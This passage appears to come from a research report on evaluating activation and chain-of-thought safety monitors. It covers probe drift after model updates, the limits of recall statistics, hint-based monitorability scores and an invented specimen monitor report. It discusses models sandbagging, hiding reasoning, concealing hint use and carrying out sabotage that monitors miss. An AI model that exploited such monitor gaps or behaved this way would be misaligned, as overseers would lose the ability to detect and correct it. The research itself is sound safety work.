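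1. Record the model's loss at each token, its confidence and the length of its activation vector.
2. Fit a linear formula that predicts the loss from the confidence and the length.
3. Train a linear probe to predict from the activation whether the actual loss is higher than the formula predicts.
4. On new text, compute the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss after removing what confidence and length explain.

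For the smallest GPT-2 model, the correlation between probe score and loss was 0.514 without the control and 0.289 with it. Across 14 models, the control removed an average of 60.3% of the correlation (range 43.8–75.8%). Most of what the probes appeared to learn from the activations was therefore available from the output.

Confidence is only one feature of the output, so Carmichael added a stricter control. A small network learned to predict the loss from the model's final layer, and the correlation then had to survive removing that prediction too. Some of the results were:

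| Model | Correlation after controlling for confidence | Correlation after the stricter control |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.263 | 0.144 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | −0.002 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated data | 0.100 | −0.012 |

Carmichael treats correlations of 0.15 or less after the confidence control as too weak to use, because random and undertrained probes can score close to that. The last five models in the table fall below this threshold. Using other layers and more flexible probes did not raise any of them to the level of the healthy Pythia models, which began at about 0.21.

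Pythia 1.4B had a usable signal early in training, with a correlation of 0.314, but lost it as its predictions improved. A slightly smaller Pythia model kept its signal, so better prediction does not always destroy it. All three Pythia runs that lost the signal had 24 layers and 16 attention heads. Other Pythia models differed in both numbers, so the comparison can't show which number matters.

These results concern only prediction error. A high loss at one token means that the model gave that token a low probability, which is very different from deceiving someone. The five models with no usable signal for prediction error might still represent deception clearly, and a good signal doesn't guarantee that a model does. On a set of plausible falsehoods, the probes were close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.57.

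The practical gain was also small where the signal survived. Carmichael let each monitor flag 20% of tokens and counted the errors that the probe flagged and confidence missed. For the smallest GPT-2 model, these were 14.9% of all errors. With random flagging, the figure would have been 13.0%, because confidence misses about 65% of errors and a random monitor flags a fifth of those. The probe therefore improved on random flagging by 1.9 percentage points. In three question-answering tasks, probes usually caught 10.9–13.4% of errors that confidence missed, but Carmichael did not compute what random flagging would have achieved there.

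For a safety property, an evaluator can compare a monitor that reads only outputs, a probe that reads only activations, and a combination of the two, all at the same false-positive rate. Suppose there are 100 episodes of deception. The output monitor catches 70 and the probe catches 75, but 65 of these are the same episodes, so adding the probe catches only ten more. Ten overstates the gain if running both monitors doubles the number of false alarms. For a fair comparison, the evaluator tightens the combination's thresholds to restore the original false-positive rate, then measures its recall.

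The choice of cases also matters, since activations can't add much when the text already contains the information the monitor needs. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* presents nine tasks in which people and language models reading a model's written reasoning often did no better than chance. Such tasks leave more room to measure what a probe can add.

### Coverage of written reasoning

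Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor can read this text, but doing so helps only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage as whether the text contains all the reasoning that a person with the user's expertise would need to reach the same answer.

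The test uses hard problems because the model may solve easy ones without relying on its chain of thought, then add an explanation afterwards. It uses only problems the model solved correctly because poor reasoning on a failed problem could reflect confusion instead of hidden steps. Another language model then grades each chain of thought from 0, for none of the necessary steps, to 4, for all of them. Detours and mistakes do not lower the grade as long as the necessary steps are there.

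To check the grader, the researchers deleted random paragraphs or an important step from good chains of thought, and the coverage scores fell. They then tested five models from 2025, which scored between 95.3% and 99.4% of the maximum.

Coverage is a useful warning sign, but a high score doesn't show that the model used the reasoning it wrote. A chain of thought could contain a complete and correct proof even if the model got its answer another way. Emmons and colleagues also designed the test for a model's ordinary behaviour, so its results are weak evidence about how a model behaves when trying to evade a monitor.

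The high scores from 2025 may not apply to newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information. One likely reason, given in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is that Astra appears to solve harder problems without writing any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute measured the difficulty of competition mathematics problems in minutes, and estimated that without written reasoning Astra could solve 30.9-minute problems half the time, compared with 3.6-minute problems for Sol. Astra may, however, have seen some of the problems in training.

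Evaluators choosing problems for the coverage test should first check that the model being tested fails them without written reasoning, because a problem that forced Sol to write out its reasoning may be easy enough for Astra to solve without doing so. Even then, good coverage on the hardest problems would be no evidence about harmful acts that need only a little thought. For those acts, an activation monitor may be the only way to see the reasoning.

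### Flagging relative to the effect of a hint

Evaluators can also test whether a monitor notices a known influence on the model's answer. They ask a question many times with and without a hint, such as a user's guess, and give the monitor the chain of thought from each run with the hint. The model would sometimes have given the hinted answer anyway, and nobody can tell in which runs, so counting every unflagged answer as a miss would overstate how often the monitor misses the hint's influence.

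The solution is to compare the monitor's flagging rate with the share of answers that the hint must have caused. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, use this version:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

score = min(1, F / R)

Here p₁ and p₀ are how often the model gives the hinted answer with and without the hint. R is the smallest share of the hinted answers that the hint could have caused, and F is the share that the monitor flags.

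Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 80 of 100 runs with the hint and 20 of 100 without it. The hint must have caused at least 60 of the 80 answers, so R is 75%. If the monitor flags 48 of the 80, F is 60% and the score is 80%.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, prove that this score is only an upper bound on the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor catches. It assumes that the monitor spent its flags on answers the hint caused. In the example, all 48 flags could have gone to the 60 hint-caused answers, which gives 80%. But the monitor could also have flagged the 20 other answers, leaving only 28 flags for the 60, or 47%. The general lower bound is

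lower bound = max(0, (F + R − 1) / R)

The two bounds are equal when the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint, so evaluators should prefer hints that point to answers the model would not otherwise give.

Using only the upper bound can make a change look like an improvement when it may not be one. Fu and colleagues trained models to describe how hints affected them. For one small model on logic problems, the score based on the upper bound rose by 12.45 points, while the score based on the lower bound fell by 6.22. Both scores included a penalty for flagging runs in which the model did not give the hinted answer. Without such a penalty, a monitor that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

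Weak hints also make the score unreliable. If a hint raises the rate of an answer from 50% to 52%, R is about 4%, and a monitor that flags one such answer in 25 scores 100%. With few samples, a hint may also appear to have an effect when it has none, and a monitor that correctly flags nothing then scores zero.

In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how this misled them at OpenAI. During one training run, the model mostly stopped sandbagging, and chance differences between samples dominated the monitor's score on a sandbagging test. The score appeared to fall, as if the model were learning to hide its reasoning.

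The researchers' correction splits the 30 runs per condition for each question. They use 18 to decide whether the hint has a clear effect, requiring a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors, and compute the score from the other 12. Using the same runs for both steps would favour questions where luck had exaggerated the effect. If fewer than 10% of questions show a clear effect, the researchers report no score.

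Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang studied models that pass each token through the same layers several times, which lets the models do more reasoning without writing it down. One such model, when told to conceal its use of a hint on logic problems, scored 77.9% with four passes and 41.8% with eight. But extra passes made little difference on five of the eight tasks. The results are probably noisier because the researchers used only four runs per question. They kept only questions where the hint seemed to help at every number of passes, which removes some but not all of the noise.

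An evaluator could test a probe or an NLA the same way, by having it read the activations instead of the text. If the activation monitor flagged a hint's effect that the text monitor missed, that would be direct evidence of what activations add. But most hints in these tests are harmless, and a monitor that detects them may not detect a plan to cause damage.

### How much a limited number of samples can show

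An NLA that reads 50 random tokens per transcript, as in the measurements of test awareness, misses content present at 1% of tokens about 60% of the time. In general, if a share q of the tokens carries the relevant content, the chance that n random tokens include none of them is

P(miss) = (1 − q)^n

If 1% of tokens are relevant (q = 1%), it takes 299 tokens to reduce the chance of missing them all to 5%. If only 0.1% are relevant, it takes 2,995.

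These figures assume that the monitor always recognises the content when it reads the right token. If it does so only half the time, the effective share falls to 0.5%, and a sample of 50 tokens misses the content 78% of the time. Misses also become more common when the content is spread unevenly across transcripts. If half the transcripts have relevant content at 0.1% of tokens and the other half at 1.9%, the average is still 1%, but samples of 50 tokens miss it in 67% of transcripts.

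Reading more tokens increases false alarms if a single suspicious description is enough to flag a transcript. If one token in 1,000 produces a false alarm and errors are independent, reading 50 tokens per transcript would flag about 5% of harmless transcripts, and reading 299 would flag about 26%. Evaluators must therefore measure the false-positive rate for whole transcripts, using the same number of tokens as in deployment. Running a simple probe on every token and using the NLA only where the probe's score is high takes less compute, but it misses whatever the probe misses.

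The number of dangerous test cases limits what an evaluator can conclude about recall. Suppose a monitor catches all 300 of them. A monitor with a true miss rate of 1% would still do this about 5% of the time, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. The result therefore rules out miss rates above 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. In general, after n cases with no misses, the upper limit is

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

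Showing that a monitor misses fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous cases would take about 3,000 such cases with no misses. If the monitor misses three of 300, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 2.6%.

Conditional recall is measured only on cases where the model would do the dangerous thing. In the worked example at the start, the monitor caught 40 of the 100 answered requests, so a 95% interval for its conditional recall runs from about 31% to 50%. Gemma answered only 12 of Karne's blunt requests, and Latent Guard caught two of those, which is consistent with a true recall anywhere from 2% to 48%. At that rate, it would take about 16,000 harmful requests to get 300 answered ones.

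These bounds assume that the test cases are independent. If 300 cases are variations on ten scenarios, and the monitor's result is the same for every version of a scenario, the evaluator effectively has only ten cases. If the monitor catches all ten, the upper limit on its miss rate is 26%.

The bounds also assume that the test cases are a random sample of the dangerous cases that will occur in deployment. Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of Karne's blunt requests but only 40% of the indirect versions. A test of only blunt requests would therefore have suggested a miss rate of about 1%, and adding more of them would only have made that misleading figure more precise. If 5% of dangerous cases in deployment are of a kind the test omits, and the monitor misses all of them, its true miss rate is at least 5%, however well it did on the test.

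An evaluator who knows how common each kind of case is in deployment can measure recall for each kind and weight the results by frequency. This is rarely possible for deception or sabotage because, as critics of percentage-of-loss scores point out, nobody can list the dangerous inputs in advance. Attackers also look for whatever the monitor misses, so the lowest recall for any kind of case may be a better guide to the risk than the average.

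## Re-measuring after the model changes and reporting the result

A completeness score applies to one monitor on one version of a model. Developers often train a deployed model further or quantise it, which means storing its weights less precisely to save memory. Either change can shift the directions the model uses to represent information, while the monitor still reads the old ones. The monitor raises no error when this happens, so its readings can become wrong without looking any different.

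### How probes go out of date

Dingeto fitted probes to small models and then trained the models further. In all three training runs, the probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps, although the information they had been reading was still there. To recover it, Dingeto collected about 7,000 pairs of activations, one from each version of the model, and fitted an affine map (a matrix A and a constant shift b) from the new activations to the old:

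h_old ≈ A h_new + b

The fit needs no labels because its target is the old activation. The original probes regained their accuracy on the mapped activations in all nine cases, including those where probes were moved between models trained from different random seeds. Rotating the activations recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Recovering the rest required stretching or skewing them along 16 to 64 directions.

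Realignment cannot help if training has removed the information or made it unreadable to linear probes. Dingeto found an example by taking a model trained with RECAP, which adds a loss to keep chosen words decodable, and continuing to train it without that loss. The AUROC of newly fitted probes for one group of these words fell from 0.98 to 0.83 within 250 steps and to 0.79 by step 2,000, close to the 0.77 for an ordinary model. Applying the loss at every tenth step kept the AUROC at 0.85, so developers who use RECAP have to keep applying its loss during later training.

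Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes for four properties on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and applied them unchanged to updated versions of the models. This gave 2,520 combinations of model, property, update, layer and seed. After quantisation, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 1–3% of cases. After fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, AUROC fell by at least that much in 43% of cases, and in 54% when the LoRA training used a quantised model. In about one in seven fine-tuned cases, AUROC ended below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable.

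The damage also depended on the property. These figures combine all the updates:

| Probe | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57% |
| Harmful requests | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21% |
| Requests to refuse | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 8% |

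The high-stakes probe lost very little AUROC but almost 12 points of recall at a false-positive rate a developer might use. An evaluator who checked only AUROC after an update would probably have kept the probe.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models. Each base model had a chat successor and a reasoning successor, the latter trained on text from a stronger model. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors, but the probes' AUROC changed only by between −0.011 and +0.027. Some of the rotation may have been at right angles to the probes' directions, where it would not affect their scores.

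The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words, and Duan's most stable probe used the same prompts. The reading position may also matter. Duan read the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, just before the answer, while Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of the plain prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared similar positions using probes for a text's authorship. The probes transferred between base and post-trained models with little loss when reading the text itself, but only partially when reading the position where the model forms its answer.

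A probe's threshold may stop working well after the model changes, even where its AUROC remains high. With the threshold unchanged, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29–42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the reasoning models.

Most out-of-date probes seem to be repairable. In a further test of 216 cases, Duan found 111 that needed repair, and an affine map fitted without labels repaired all of them. A repair counted if it recovered half the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70, which is a lenient standard, but the personal-information probes returned almost exactly to their original level. Maps fitted on shuffled pairs made the probes worse. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that newly fitted probes work well even after researchers train a model against a harmfulness detector. Some later layers became harder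 to read, but only when the researchers also kept retraining the detector.

An affine map translates the updated model's activations into the old model's activation space, where a goal that the model acquired during the update may have no counterpart. Realignment can therefore restore a probe's ability to detect what it used to detect, but it gives no assurance about anything the model has newly learned.

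### Applying an NLA to a fine-tuned model

Training a new natural language autoencoder (NLA) takes far more compute than fitting a new probe, so developers would like to reuse the old one. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models on fine-tuned versions of those models. For each model, they used 20 versions trained to conceal a secret word. They measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations, as a squared distance divided by the original variance, and how much the fraction of variance explained (FVE) changed:

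| Model | Median shift, neutral prompts | Median shift, secret-word prompts | Change in FVE, neutral prompts | Change in FVE, secret-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.09 | 0.30 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.10 | 0.26 | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.10 | 0.52 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.18 | 0.72 | −0.08 | −0.31 |

For Llama, checking only neutral prompts would have understated the loss about fourfold, so evaluators should re-measure on text related to what the fine-tuning taught. The size of the shift doesn't fully predict the loss, since Gemma-3-27B also shifted a lot but lost little. Heavier training can make an NLA useless. The original Qwen NLA could not reconstruct the activations of Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code. These comparisons are based on ten prompts of each kind, read at four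 positions.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues computed the mean and variance once, on the original model's activations for neutral prompts, and used them for every version:

FVE (shared reference) = 1 − (mean squared error on the new model / variance of the reference activations)

Suppose the original variance is 0.40 and the NLA's error is 0.10, so its FVE is 0.75. After fine-tuning, the error falls to 0.08, but the activations also become more alike and their variance falls to 0.25. If the evaluator divides by the new variance, FVE drops to 0.68, although the reconstructions have become more accurate. If the evaluator keeps the original variance as the shared reference, FVE rises to 0.80.

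Using the same reference for each version makes their scores comparable, but the new model's score is no longer strictly a share of its own variance. For example, a monitor that always output the original mean would not necessarily score 0 on the new model. Qwen's score may also have improved only because fine-tuning made its activations easier to reconstruct. Publishing the squared errors and both variances lets readers check.

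NLAs can also help identify what an update changed. The researchers ran the same neutral prompts through both versions of a model, subtracted one set of activations from the other and had the verbaliser describe the difference. For most of the secret-keeping models, at least one description named the secret word, often from positions before the user's message. The method did less well on three models with broader bad behaviour, where its findings received an average grade of 2.7 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for the best existing method and 1.8 for an agent that could only question the models. An evaluator could use such descriptions to choose topics for re-testing.

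### When to re-measure, realign or retrain

These results suggest the following procedure:

1. After quantisation alone, run the unchanged monitor on a small stored set of dangerous and harmless cases. Serious losses are rare but not unknown.
2. After any training that changes the weights, repeat the full evaluation, including text related to the new training, and reset the threshold on harmless cases.
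3. If a probe's recall at the intended false-positive rate has fallen by more than sampling error would explain, fit an affine map on unlabelled pairs and measure again.
4. If the realigned probe still falls short, train a new one on labelled activations from the new model.
5. If the new probe also fails, try another layer or position, because the information may no longer be available at the old one.

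For an NLA, the third and fourth steps mean training it further or replacing it. Nobody has yet shown that an affine map restores an NLA's descriptions.

Step 3 requires activations from the old model, so developers should keep the old version until they have finished realigning. The step also requires enough test cases. With 300 dangerous cases and 90% recall, the 95% confidence interval is about ±3.4 percentage points, so a small decline would be hard to detect. Running both versions on the same cases makes the comparison more sensitive.

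A developer with hundreds of probes may not be able to check them all at once. Duan trained a model to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before the update, such as each probe's layer and original accuracy. In most tests, it ranked the failures better than simple averages did, so it can help a developer decide which probes to check first, though Duan advises against using it to skip the check.

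### What an honest report contains

A report should let readers connect each score to the conditions that produced it, so it needs to state the exact model version, layer, token positions and text. It should also give total and content variance, with the reference used for them. For the substitution test, it should give all three losses and name the baseline. It should show the omission rate next to the accuracy of a probe for the same facts, and conditional recall next to the false-positive rate. It should give claim accuracy separately for themes and specific details, and a report on an NLA should add the share of claims judged grounded in the claim-reversal audit. The report should end by listing what the evaluators did not test.

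The following example uses an imaginary coding agent and invented numbers. The monitor combines a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a language model that reads the labels of the SAE's active features, summarises them and flags suspicious transcripts.

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 4.1, quantised as in deployment |
| Monitor | SAE trained on version 4.0, with the threshold reset on version 4.1 |
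| Layer and positions | Layer 40 of 60, all tokens in the agent's responses |
| Text | 2,000 coding transcripts outside the SAE's training data |
| Total variance explained | 96%, using the mean and variance of version 4.0 |
| Content variance explained | 73% (the largest direction holds 85% of the variance) |
| Control with frozen random directions | 58% of content variance |
| Loss recovered | 96% (losses of 2.00 normally, 2.08 with reconstructions and 4.00 with the average activation) |
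| Known facts, corrected for guessing | Probe 80%, monitor 62% |
| True claims about the transcript | 91% of themes, 70% of specific details |
| False-positive rate | 1% of 10,000 harmless transcripts |
| Recall in all staged sabotage tests | 450 of 500 (90%) |
| Recall when the agent considered sabotage and declined | 441 of 450 (98%) |
| Recall when the agent carried out sabotage | 9 of 50 (18%) |
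| Not tested | Sabotage spread over several sessions, languages other than English, agents trained to evade the monitor |

The recall on completed sabotage disqualifies this monitor. It missed 41 of the 50 episodes in which the agent did the damage, and the upper end of the 95% interval for recall on these episodes is only about 31%. Overall recall is 90% only because the agent declined in nine tests out of ten. The variance and loss scores, which average over ordinary transcripts, did not reveal the problem. To tell whether this is a storage gap or a readout gap, the developers could fit a probe on activations from completed sabotage and test it on episodes it has not seen.

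### A broader evaluation framework

The survey by Barez and colleagues proposes evaluating any interpretability method on five dimensions:

| Dimension | What the evaluator measures | Coverage in the specimen |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether the importance scores for model components match the effects of changing them | None |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour or activation the method accounts for | Variance and loss recovered |
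| Stability | Whether findings persist across seeds, settings and paraphrases | None |
| Causal validity | Whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour | Sufficiency only, through the substitution test |
| Human interpretability | Whether explanations help people predict behaviour or fix errors | None |

Some of the gaps in the specimen are worth filling. For stability, the evaluators could train the SAE with several seeds and report the range of conditional recall. For human interpretability, the survey defines an explanation's utility as

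utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

If people predicted the agent's next action correctly 70% of the time with the monitor's summaries and 62% with the transcript alone, the utility would be 8 percentage points. A monitor with accurate summaries could still have a utility near zero if people could predict the action just as well from the transcript alone.

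The framework does not separately cover the truth of individual claims, the false-positive rate, or recall on cases where the model does the dangerous thing. This is understandable, since Barez and colleagues designed it mainly for explanations of how a model works, and a monitor also has to raise alarms. Their view that strong methods should do well on all five dimensions seems too strict for a monitor. A probe that reliably caught completed sabotage would be valuable even if nobody could explain how it worked, and the Jacobian lens gives useful readings although it accounts for little of the variance.

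Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are not the only reasonable ones, that pass marks may lack a theoretical basis, and that measuring all five dimensions could be too expensive for large studies. When money is short, studies of safety monitors should measure recall on dangerous cases first.

### What a deployment decision can rest on

Barez and colleagues warn that partial coverage can create false confidence. In their hypothetical example, researchers examine 30% of a model's computations and report finding no deception circuit, but one lies in the other 70%. They recommend that researchers state how much they examined and limit the claim to that part. They also want developers to combine interpretability with behavioural and adversarial testing, and to track how their tools perform on live data after deployment.

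The specimen monitor illustrates how little an absence of alarms can mean. Suppose that 1% of transcripts in some high-risk setting contain completed sabotage. Someone who relied on the overall recall of 90% would calculate that an unflagged transcript has a 0.1% chance of containing sabotage. With the correct recall of 18%, the chance is 0.83%, hardly lower than before the monitor read it:

P(sabotage | no flag) = (0.01 × 0.82) / (0.01 × 0.82 + 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0083

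A report like the specimen can therefore justify not relying on a monitor, while a good report can justify using one as an additional safeguard, for the kinds of danger it covers and until the next update. Treating a lack of alarms as proof that a model has no hidden goals would require much more confidence in the monitor. In 2025, Google DeepMind judged that interpretability was still far from providing that confidence. Researchers have since developed NLAs and the Jacobian lens, but the false claims in NLA descriptions and the low recall of activation monitors on requests a model answers suggest that the judgement still holds.

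A report also helps only if the decision-maker understands it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that the existence of a safety document no longer proves that anyone understands it, because developers work under time pressure and AI can write documents that merely look coherent. They propose that decision-makers give evidence that they understand the system, the safety argument, the decision and how they have framed it. For each, decision-makers should be able to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise, and should list what they do not understand and whether it matters.

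For the specimen, an assessor might ask the decision-maker to predict what the monitor would do if the agent sabotaged ten projects. Someone who had read only the overall recall would expect about nine alarms, but the right answer is about two. Under the proposal, the assessor would also check whether each simplification in the safety argument is true enough for the decision. Treating explained variance as a measure of completeness may be acceptable for comparing two SAEs, but it would not be acceptable for deciding whether to give the agent access to important systems.

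Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They report that the exercise improved the safety argument and the design of the system. They also found that companies in this position would benefit from safety cases for the underlying models, which developers do not currently provide. They devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet given them to anyone, so it is unknown whether passing them leads to better decisions.
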